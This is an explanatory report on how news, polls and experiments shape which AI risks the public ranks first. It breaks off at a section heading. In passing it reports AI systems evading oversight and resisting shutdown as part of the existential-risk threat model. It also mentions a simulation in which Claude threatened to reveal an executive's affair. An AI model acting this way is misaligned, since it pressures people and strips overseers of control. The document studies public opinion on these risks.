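# How media coverage changes which AI risks the public puts first

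## AI risks in the media, and how media effects are studied

Most people learn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from news reports, films, podcasts and famous people. Few of them build AI systems, and nobody has lived through the most extreme dangers, such as human extinction. Writers and social scientists have asked since the 1920s how second-hand information shapes what the public worries about. Research on public attitudes to AI is more recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, more than half of which dated from 2023 or 2024.

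The public's ranking of AI risks matters in practice because governments and AI developers now consult the public on how AI systems should behave and which failures to prevent first. If a few weeks of headlines can change that ranking, the result of a consultation depends partly on when it takes place.

Journalists have told several stories about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals to see how people make sense of AI. They draw on earlier work, including Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for uses such as healthcare. They also draw on Gilardi and colleagues, who sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a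 balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should be faster.

### Four threat models

A threat model is a person's idea of how AI could do harm, including who or what causes the harm, how it happens, and who is harmed. Two people who both call AI dangerous may have threat models with almost nothing in common. For example, one may imagine a machine that nobody can switch off, while the other imagines a daughter who talks to a chatbot all night.

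*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks by origin into malicious use by people, malfunctions of the systems, and systemic effects of wide deployment. The report surveys the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. Much of the public argument concerns four threat models, which cut across these categories.

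The first is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control of its future. Here the cause is the AI system itself. Developers build a system whose goals conflict with what they intended, which researchers call misalignment. The system becomes able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, and people can no longer correct it. This list of abilities comes from the International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Some call it implausible, as ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes in its own summary, and others think it likely enough to take seriously. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the concern to artificial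 superintelligence, systems that match or substantially exceed the best human performance across important domains, and says that nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that such systems would stay controllable.

AI can cause job loss when employers give it cognitive work that they used to pay people to do. If new jobs do not appear fast enough, employment and wages fall. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

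Companion risk is harm from emotional reliance on chatbots, including damage to relationships and to children's mental health. A user who turns to a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees may spend less time with other people and get bad replies in a crisis. Companion apps have tens of millions of users. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show growing loneliness and less social contact, but Anthis and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

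People use AI to produce misinformation cheaply as text, images and video, and AI systems sometimes generate false claims unprompted. Some readers believe the falsehoods and others stop trusting accurate reports too, which harms elections or health decisions. In experiments, AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but documented use of AI for manipulation outside the laboratory was not yet widespread in early 2026.

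Researchers often group job loss, misinformation and bias together as immediate harms, meaning harms that are already occurring or close at hand, and contrast them with extinction. Risks from AI companions also belong in this group.

Many worries fall outside the four. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks from published documents, has seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misuse by malicious actors and environmental harm. Three of the omitted worries come up often. The first is misuse by people, which covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The second is bias, where systems treat some groups worse than others, for instance in hiring. The third is the electricity, water and land used by data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Expert inventories have gaps too. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition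 of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered.

These categories overlap. A deliberate disinformation campaign, for example, is both misuse and misinformation. Someone who agrees that AI could cause human extinction may be thinking of a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help, which is also misuse. That person would want different precautions from someone who fears an AI system with its own goals.

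### Five ways coverage can change minds

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of coverage an issue gets has on how important people consider it. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda‐Setting, Priming, and Framing*, describe it in terms of salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it against other issues. Priming builds on agenda-setting, because people give more weight to issues already on their minds when they judge something else, typically a political leader.

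Framing is the effect of how an issue is presented on how people judge it. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, say that agenda-setting and priming concern whether people think about an issue, while framing concerns how they think about it. They also expect the psychological processes to differ. Exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, because spending time on a subject makes it easier to recall. Framing probably takes more attention, because a frame links two ideas, such as taxes and unemployment. A frame fails if the audience does not understand the second idea and the story does not explain it.

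Cultivation is a slower effect. George Gerbner, who developed the theory in the 1970s, argued that years of consistent portrayals, especially in television entertainment, gradually shape what viewers believe the world is like. With elite cues, people adopt a view from a leader, expert or celebrity they already trust, often without examining the reasons for it.

A hypothetical week of AI news helps separate the five. Suppose every evening bulletin carries a story about AI and lost jobs, and none mentions chatbots and children. Reporters present the layoffs more as executives' choices than as a result of the technology. A streaming service releases another drama in which a machine turns on its makers. On Friday, the leader of one political party calls AI unemployment the issue of the decade.

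| Effect | What should change | What need not change |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | More viewers put job loss first among AI dangers, and companion risk slips down the list | Their views on what to do about it |
| Priming | Viewers' overall verdict on the government depends more on how they think it handles jobs | Their rating of how it handles jobs |
| Framing | More viewers blame executives and favour rules on dismissals over limits on AI research | The rank of job loss |
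| Cultivation | Hardly anything in a week; after years, heavy viewers of such dramas find a machine revolt likelier than light viewers do | Any answer given the following Monday |
| Elite cues | The party's supporters move towards their leader's view, including those who missed the bulletins | The views of people who distrust the leader |

A poll that asked only which AI danger worries people most would detect agenda-setting but might miss framing, even if framing had changed how people think AI could cause harm. In practice, all five effects operate at once. If the party's supporters became more concerned about jobs, the cause could be the news bulletins or the party's leader, and the poll couldn't distinguish between them.

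### The television news experiments

In 1972 McCombs and Shaw reported that voters in one community thought the most important problems were the ones their media covered most. This did not show whether the coverage shaped voters' concerns or editors were responding to them. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, addressed this problem by editing the news that participants watched.

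The researchers recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements, paid them $20 and told them that the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. On the first day participants filled in a long political questionnaire, in which they rated the importance of eight national problems. On each of the next four days they came to a converted office at Yale and watched what they took to be a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had cut some stories from the middle of the tapes and spliced in others from a television archive. Participants rated the problems again 24 hours after the last broadcast. None of them voiced any suspicion about the study's purpose.

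In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes, and 15 people saw news with no defence stories. The first group ranked defence sixth of the eight problems before the experiment and second, behind inflation, afterwards. Its rank held steady in the other group. The second experiment, in February 1981, had three groups of 14 or 15 people, and each group saw repeated stories on either defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second in the group that saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth in its group. Inflation's rank did not change, although it got the most airtime, with eight stories and 21 minutes. Participants had initially scored its importance at 18.5 out of 20 on average, so it had hardly any room to rise.

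The changes in rank look larger than the changes in opinion that produced them. The importance score ran from 4 to 20 and added up answers to four questions: how important the problem was, whether the government should do more, how much the participant cared and how often they talked about it. After adjusting for starting scores, the defence group in the first experiment finished about 1.7 points above the comparison group, which was enough to move defence above four other problems. The same thing can happen in any poll that reports only the order of AI dangers, because a small shift in opinion can reorder dangers with similar scores.

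The experiments also found evidence of priming, but it was less consistent. Participants had rated Jimmy Carter's handling of each problem and his presidency as a whole, and Iyengar and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In the second experiment, the correlation for defence was 0.88 among people who had watched the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. In the first experiment, the pattern held for ratings of Carter's overall performance but reversed for ratings of his competence.

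Memory did not explain the shifts, since people who recalled more of the stories had not moved further. Participants who listed more objections to a story changed their priorities less, and they tended to know the most about politics. This gives some reason to expect strong agenda-setting on a new and technical subject such as AI, where most viewers have few objections ready, but the experiments did not test such a subject.

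The groups were tiny, and participants' responses were not fully independent, because the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions rather than individuals, and people in a session occasionally chatted. In the second experiment, only three sessions saw each version of the news. The effects lasted at least a day, but nobody measured them after a week. Iyengar and colleagues also concede that their participants represented no identifiable population. The experiments do establish that extra coverage alone can raise the importance viewers give a problem, as it did for two of the three problems in the second experiment.

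### A framing experiment, and a purer one

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local television news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a question of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who saw the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service instead of television, gave the same result.

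The frames changed how important participants thought public order was, but not how readily ideas of free speech and public order came to mind relative to each other. This mechanism fits the view that framing is not a smaller-scale form of agenda-setting.

The usual example of how large such effects can be is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these respondents, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read the same two options described in terms of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. Only 22% chose it, so the change in wording reduced its share by 50 percentage points.

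Only the wording differed between those two groups, which is rare in news experiments. Scheufele and Tewksbury complain that many so-called framing studies compare messages with different content, such as the financial risks of an issue and its social consequences, and so measure ordinary persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar go further and argue that researchers now use the word "framing" for so many media effects that it explains almost nothing. The complaint also applies to research on AI coverage. An article about extinction and an article about biased hiring software have different subjects, so a difference between their readers may come from new information, the mere mention of a danger or the presentation, even if the study's title includes the word "framing".

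### Experiments, before-and-after studies and repeated polls

Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and another 12.4% used survey experiments. An ordinary one-time survey can describe opinion but cannot explain it. Most of the evidence on the effects of coverage comes from three other designs.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different material before answering questions. A control group sees nothing or something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, so a later gap too large for chance to explain must come from the material. Suppose 1,000 people read an article about extinction and 1,000 read one about gardening, and afterwards 40% of the first group and 34% of the second put extinction first among AI dangers. The effect size, meaning how big a difference the material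 made, is 6 percentage points.

Another 2,000 people would give a slightly different figure, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. In the invented example, the interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points, so the article almost certainly had an effect, though perhaps a small one. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the same 6-point gap would run from about minus 7 to plus 19, which is consistent with no effect.

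Many studies use rating scales, and researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If worry averages 4.3 out of 7 among people who read an article and 4.0 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2, which by convention counts as small. About 58% of the readers would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if they had not read the article.

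Survey experiments provide the best evidence of cause because they assign participants at random. But they measure the effect of one piece of material on people who had to look at it, usually within minutes. Outside the experiment, many of those people would have scrolled past the article or read a rebuttal the next day. The result also depends on what the control group reads. An article on extinction may seem to raise concern about AI of every kind if the control group reads about gardening, but only to shift attention from one danger to another if the control group reads about job loss.

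A pre-post study questions the same people before and after exposure, often with no unexposed comparison group. If 20% of the audience at a public talk put extinction first beforehand and 45% do so afterwards, the researcher can see which people changed their answers, but it is harder to tell why. The talk may have persuaded them, they may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for, or the first questionnaire may have made them think more about the subject. If a week passed between the questionnaires, they also saw other news. People who attend a talk on AI may also be more willing to change their minds than people who stay at home. Adding a randomly chosen comparison group removes most of these doubts about cause, and the New Haven experiments combined such a group with before-and-after questionnaires.

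In a repeated poll, a polling organisation puts the same question to a fresh sample of the population every few weeks or months. The poll reaches people who would never sign up for a talk, and it measures the effect of coverage as they encountered it, mixed with the effects of everything else they saw. Between two polls of 1,000 people, a shift of 3 points from a level near 40% is well within sampling error. Polls can show when a larger shift happened, but its cause remains uncertain. If concern about jobs rises in a month of heavy coverage, the cause may be the coverage or the layoffs being reported, which people also heard about from relatives and colleagues.

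To investigate whether coverage affects opinions, pollsters sometimes ask respondents what they have read or watched, then compare those who report seeing a lot of coverage with those who report seeing little. *Messages received*, Larry Bartels's 1993 article on media exposure in political campaigns, contains the standard warning about this method. People report their own exposure inaccurately, and their errors can correlate with their opinions, especially when the question names a specific issue. Someone who already fears extinction may remember one segment about it and forget ten on other topics, so the segment will seem to have caused the fear.

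## Knowing of a risk, believing it, worrying about it and ranking it first

Researchers who study AI coverage differ over what to measure and how. A reader who "adopts" a threat model might start bringing it up in conversation, or might only agree with it when a pollster describes it. An article could persuade thousands of readers without changing what any of them talk about.

Awareness of AI is a poor guide to how people view its risks. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 95% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI, but people can hear about AI without learning of any particular danger. Studies that look beyond awareness generally use one of five measures.

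### Five measures of adopting a threat model

One test is to ask an unprompted question, which gives people no list of answers, and see whether they name the risk. Gallup (2026) asks Americans one such question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the monthly results for April to October 2026 in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, AI is not a separate category. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, never got more than 1%. In October, 17% named inflation.

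*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center's report on a June 2025 survey, also used an open question, but the question was already about the risks of AI. The 57% of adults who rated those risks to society as high gave their main reason in their own words. Of these people, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control it, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Those figures are roughly 15%, 10%, 10% and 6% of all adults. Control is the reason closest to existential risk, but the category is broader than that, and Pew illustrates it with an answer from a man who expects regulation to arrive too slowly.

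Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, lists similar concerns. People who called AI unsafe mostly wrote about inaccurate information, bad actors and weak control. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of open-ended responses mentioned the films *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Pollsters measure belief in a risk by asking how likely it is. In spring 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans whether progress in AI would "increase or decrease the total number of jobs available in the United States", and 64% said decrease. Other pollsters got higher figures that year: 70% in March for Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 71% in June for Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), which asked about the next 20 years, and 79% for Gallup (2026), which asked about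 the next 10.

Answers about extinction vary much more. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), cites two higher figures. In an October 2025 YouGov and Yahoo News poll, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and in a September 2026 POLITICO poll, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk of it.

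Worry also depends on how bad a harm would be and how close it feels. YouGov asked employed people how concerned they were about "the possibility of AI resulting in your losing your job" or a cut in their hours or salary. Only 36% were very or somewhat concerned, although 41% of the same workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. Many people who expect job losses evidently don't expect to lose their own jobs.

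Worry about a risk can also be more common than belief in it. In August 2025, 44% of Americans thought that AI would increase misinformation and disinformation, and a third thought it would reduce them, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos. The questions differ, but the word "could" probably explains some of the gap, since a person can worry about an outcome without expecting it.

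Ranking questions force a choice between risks that people might otherwise all call serious. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30, 2026) asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human use was the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

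Willingness to act is the hardest of the five to measure in a survey. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but that burden falls on companies, not on the person answering. In a message test, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first and existential risk last, but the test did not estimate how many people would sign. As an example of actual behaviour, SmarterArticles cites a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

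### How the order of risks changes with the question

The Quinnipiac poll release reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and later gives a comparison between humans and autonomous agents. A headline based only on the 73% figure could lead readers to conclude that Americans fear the machines most, while one based only on the comparison could suggest that they fear other people more.

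Both results can be true of the same respondents. Since 73% were concerned about survival and 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not choose the agents. These people have more than one fear, and in the comparison they had to pick the larger one.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The poll supports only the narrower claim that more Americans choose human misuse when they have to choose between the two risks. It counts a respondent who finds them nearly equal the same as one who dismisses autonomous AI altogether. The options also don't separate existential risks from smaller ones. Someone who fears extinction from a terrorist's virus belongs with the 52% who chose misuse, while someone who pictures an AI agent emptying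 bank accounts belongs with the 33% who chose autonomous AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days before the Quinnipiac release, did not use a forced choice and reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Polls in the same month can therefore find this fear in a majority of the population or in a third of it, depending on whether respondents have to weigh it against something else.

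Rating scales have the opposite weakness, because they allow ties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on September 24–28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the survey doesn't show which aim ranks higher. The scale did separate these aims from others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

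Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who called the loss of jobs, including his own, his number one concern about AI. If he had rated both job loss and human control extremely important, the survey would not have shown which he put first.

Small changes in the wording of a question can change which risk worries more people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, while about two-thirds feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions. In a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The Seismic survey covered five countries rather than just the United States, but its questions were also different. People can worry that AI will disrupt relationships,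 for instance by keeping teenagers on their phones, without expecting anyone to replace a human relationship with an AI companion.

Wording matters even more for extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked in June 2025 about AI causing the end of the human race on Earth, 43% were concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% came more than a year later, after a month of prominent warnings, so wording cannot explain all of the 30-point difference. But Quinnipiac asked about a system that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker idea than one that ends the human race. In a later YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 79% for technology's effects on children's development and 84% for its effects on misinformation. Extinction might have come close to the others if YouGov had used Quinnipiac's phrase.

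Rankings of longer lists can also be hard to interpret. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which participants rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored well above the rest, but the other scores were so close that their order means very little.

### AI among the country's other problems

A person can rank extinction first among AI risks and still rarely think about AI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Respondents ranked the use of AI as less important than several other problems, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

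In *The Argument*'s poll a year later, 6% of American voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. But Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that in a June 2026 survey by the research firm Public First, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Public First asked about the next five years, while Gallup asks about today. People who think AI will be a serious problem in 2030 can say so to Public First and still give Gallup a different answer. Public First also listed AI development as an option, whereas Gallup's respondents have to think of it themselves. The surveys also covered different countries, but that probably matters less, since people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic in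 the Public First survey.

Issue rankings also undercount some AI risks because people name them as other problems. A driver who fears self-driving trucks might tell Gallup that the biggest problem is jobs, and the interviewer would have no reason to record a worry about AI. Parents worried about chatbots might say mental health, and someone worried about fake videos might say the media. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly describe AI as one of a wider set of pressures that people feel are making life less stable. So unemployment's place above AI in Seismic's ranking does not show that people care little about AI taking jobs. Existential risk doesn't fit under a familiar issue in this way, so its near-absence from Gallup's answers is better evidence that few people put it first.

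### The voter who expects extinction and worries about prices

Suppose a voter tells a pollster that AI will likely cause human extinction. When the pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she says prices. She also uses a chatbot every day.

None of her answers is strange on its own. Jain reports that 27% call extinction likely, Gallup that 17% name inflation, and YouGov that 18% use AI tools at least daily. If the three answers were unrelated, fewer than one American in 100 would give all of them. The real figure may be lower, because Civiqs found that the most frequent users hold highly positive opinions of AI. But the tension between her first two answers is common. In *The Argument*'s poll, 25% of voters called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely.

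If someone says AI is likely to cause human extinction but ranks food prices as a bigger concern, the simplest explanation is that she is inconsistent. Extinction would kill everyone she buys food for, so if she thinks it likely, she can hardly believe that food prices matter more. She also gives attention, and perhaps money, to the technology she expects to cause it. SmarterArticles similarly argues that majorities with real convictions about smoking in public places or same-sex marriage built campaigns around them, while belief in AI extinction has produced almost nothing comparable.

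This argument is weak because she answered questions about different things. She may expect extinction in 60 years and think prices are the problem today. She may also doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and a voter who thinks the government can't solve a problem has some reason to name one it can. Her chatbot use is even weaker evidence, because one customer leaving would not change the odds of extinction, just as cancelling one flight would not measurably help the climate.

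She may instead mean what she says about extinction but seldom think about it, which would give the issue low salience. Consistent with this, YouGov found that 61% of Americans think AI will affect society a lot, but only 19% think it will affect their own lives a lot. Jain likewise argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign beforehand of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover.

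Reminding people of AI's risks does not seem to be enough to make them put AI ahead of inflation. Prominent insiders warned of extinction throughout September 2026, yet Gallup's technology category remained at 1% or less in October. If AI ranked low only because people rarely thought about it, heavy coverage should have moved it up the list, as a few minutes of news stories did for defence in the New Haven experiments. However, one month is a short test, and the midterm campaign was competing for attention.

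A respondent may also have had no view about extinction until the pollster asked. A prompted question names the risk, so she only has to agree. Estimates of the share who believe in AI extinction range from 27% to 63%, which gives this explanation some support, because a firmly held opinion should not depend so much on the phrasing. But part of the spread arises because the questions set different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would say no to "likely" and yes to "at least a moderate risk" without changing her mind.

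Some people raise the fear of losing control of AI without being prompted, so a readiness to agree with survey statements can't explain everyone's concern. In Pew's open question, about a tenth of American adults gave control as their main reason for rating AI's risks high. That group includes people worried about slow regulation, and it leaves out anyone who fears losing control but gave another reason first. Many of Public First's respondents also described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

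Some poll respondents call extinction from AI likely, then name prices when asked about the country's problems. Low salience and casual agreement together explain this better than inconsistency does. A minority probably holds the belief firmly but rarely thinks of it unprompted, while others had no opinion until they were asked and simply agreed. Existing polls cannot show how large each group is, because both groups give the same answers. Pollsters could separate them by interviewing the same people twice. Someone with a settled belief should give about the same probability a month later, even if the wording changes, while someone who was only being agreeable often would not.

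If an article raises the share of people who call extinction likely from 27% to 37%, that rise alone doesn't show whether the article changed what people believe or only made them briefly more willing to agree. A researcher who also asks an open question can at least check whether the people who changed their answer mention extinction without being prompted.

### The four threat models in late 2026

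Americans expect job loss more consistently than any other danger from AI. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, also reports pessimism about jobs across a survey of 37 countries. Yet job loss is not among the four main reasons Pew describes for rating AI's risks high. People may see it as a harm to particular workers rather than to society.

Existential risk has moved closest to the centre of public debate, but how high it scores varies most from measure to measure. Misinformation scores high on almost all of them. People mention it unprompted, it tops lists of worries, and Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 64% of respondents across many countries worry that AI content and bots are already manipulating elections.

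The risks of AI companions worry far more people than they could have affected directly. One in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, and fewer used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Seismic's survey, 69% of parents worried about their children developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Yam, discussing Pew's results on 80,000 Hours, said that among people who took a side, far more expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships than to improve it. Most of the people who worry must be relying on something other than their own use of companion chatbots, so media coverage could do much to shape their worry.

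The table uses the most recent figure for each measure. Several figures date from 2025, particularly those for companions and misinformation, and question wording varies, so small gaps between cells mean little. Percentages refer to US adults or voters unless a cell names another group. Those for naming a risk unprompted refer to people who rated AI's risks high.

| Threat model | Named unprompted | Judged likely | Worried about | Ranked against other risks | Willing to act |
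|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 17% cite control of AI; Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 27%; Jain, May–June 2026 | 73%; Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 33% worry more about autonomous agents, 52% about human misuse; Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Last of six message themes; Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Job loss | Not among the four main reasons; Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 71%; Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 36% of workers, about their own job or pay; YouGov, March–April 2026 | Level with human control as a government priority; Labow, September 2026 | First of six themes; Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 |
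| Companion risk | 27% cite lost skills and connections, a broader category; Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More expect relationships to worsen than improve; 80,000 Hours, on Pew's 2025 data | 60% in five countries, about relationships; Trippenbach and colleagues, June 2025 | No comparable figure | Children's safety second of six themes; Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Misinformation | 18% cite accurate information; Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 44%; University of South Carolina, August 2025 | 84%, about technology in general; YouGov, 2026 | In the top three of 16 concerns; Travis M., undated | Not among the six themes tested; Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 |

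## How far one article, video or talk shifts opinion

A single article or talk about AI can change people's answers within an hour, usually by a modest amount. Researchers have tested news stories, videos, written arguments and a public lecture on extinction. Most measured belief or worry and didn't ask people to rank AI dangers, so the results are better evidence of how far opinion moves than of which danger people put first.

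### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans before and after they read about AI. They recruited people without a computing background through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of five reading packets, each with seven or eight pages from three articles. After they excluded people who failed a comprehension test, 815 participants remained. The task took 38 minutes on average.

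Four of the packets explained language models or recommendation systems in neutral terms. The fifth, which 97 of the 815 people read, was about catastrophic risk. It combined extracts from a report on how AI could cause catastrophes, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, during a simulation, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

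Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and it lands heads eight times in ten. The probability of this result is about 4.4% with the fair coin and 30.2% with the weighted one, so the Bayes factor in favour of the weighted coin is about 7. If the coin lands heads five times in ten instead, the result is about nine times likelier with the fair coin. An ordinary significance test can't provide such evidence for the fair coin, because it can fail to find an effect either when there is none or when the study is too small.

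The experiment compared the hypothesis that a packet changed nothing with the hypothesis that it changed answers by some amount, with small changes assumed to be more likely than large ones. By the convention Hou and colleagues use, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence of a change, and one above 10 is strong. A factor below one-third is evidence that nothing changed, and a factor between one-third and 3 is inconclusive.

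The table gives the average change among readers of the warnings and the range of average changes in the four neutral groups. The first three rows are in points on a five-point scale, and the last two are in percentage points.

| Opinion | Readers of the warnings | Other four groups | Bayes factor for a change among readers of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 |
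| Safety testing can prevent harm and errors | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 36.87 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | 0.68 |
| AI will put human experts out of a job | +9 | −3 to +4 | 2.60 |
| AI will replace people, six questions combined | 0 | −1 to +2 | 0.14 |

The figure of 147,324 means that the readers' view of AI's effect on society almost certainly got worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse. The average fell by 0.40 of a point, which is what would happen if two readers in five moved one step down the scale and the rest stayed put. Hou and colleagues treat half a point as a small but meaningful effect on this scale. The neutral groups became slightly more positive, so the gap between them and the readers of the warnings was about half a point.

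People agreed less that humans could lose control of AI after reading several pages of warnings about it, probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time to avoid repetition. Beforehand, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among people who read the warnings.

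Readers of the warnings finished about 0.4 of a point more worried about losing control than the average of the other four groups, but only about 0.2 more worried than the two groups who read about language models. One of the articles in those groups' packets was about researchers not knowing how the models work, which may itself have been unsettling. The warnings may well have raised fear of losing control, but Hou and colleagues did not test these gaps between groups, and their own before-and-after analysis was inconclusive.

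The combined result on replacement has a Bayes factor of 0.14, which is evidence of no change. However, the six questions mix predictions with preferences. They cover whether AI will match doctors and teachers, whether people would want it to treat them or teach children, whether it will replace experts, and whether it can substitute for human company. The share of readers who would prefer an AI system to manage their medical treatment fell by 6 points, while the share who expected AI to put experts out of work rose by 9. The Bayes factor for that rise was 2.60, just short of moderate evidence. The combined score therefore can't show that the warnings left fear of job loss unchanged. There is no sign that they reduced it, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding, as the University of Zurich describes it, that people remain aware of present threats when they read apocalyptic warnings.

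The packet did not noticeably change whom people blamed when AI caused harm. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility in short scenarios. The evidence favoured no change in the rankings of users and developers, and was inconclusive for the AI system. The scenarios were about everyday errors and misuse, such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies, so participants may have seen little connection to the packet.

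### Human-like wording and framed news

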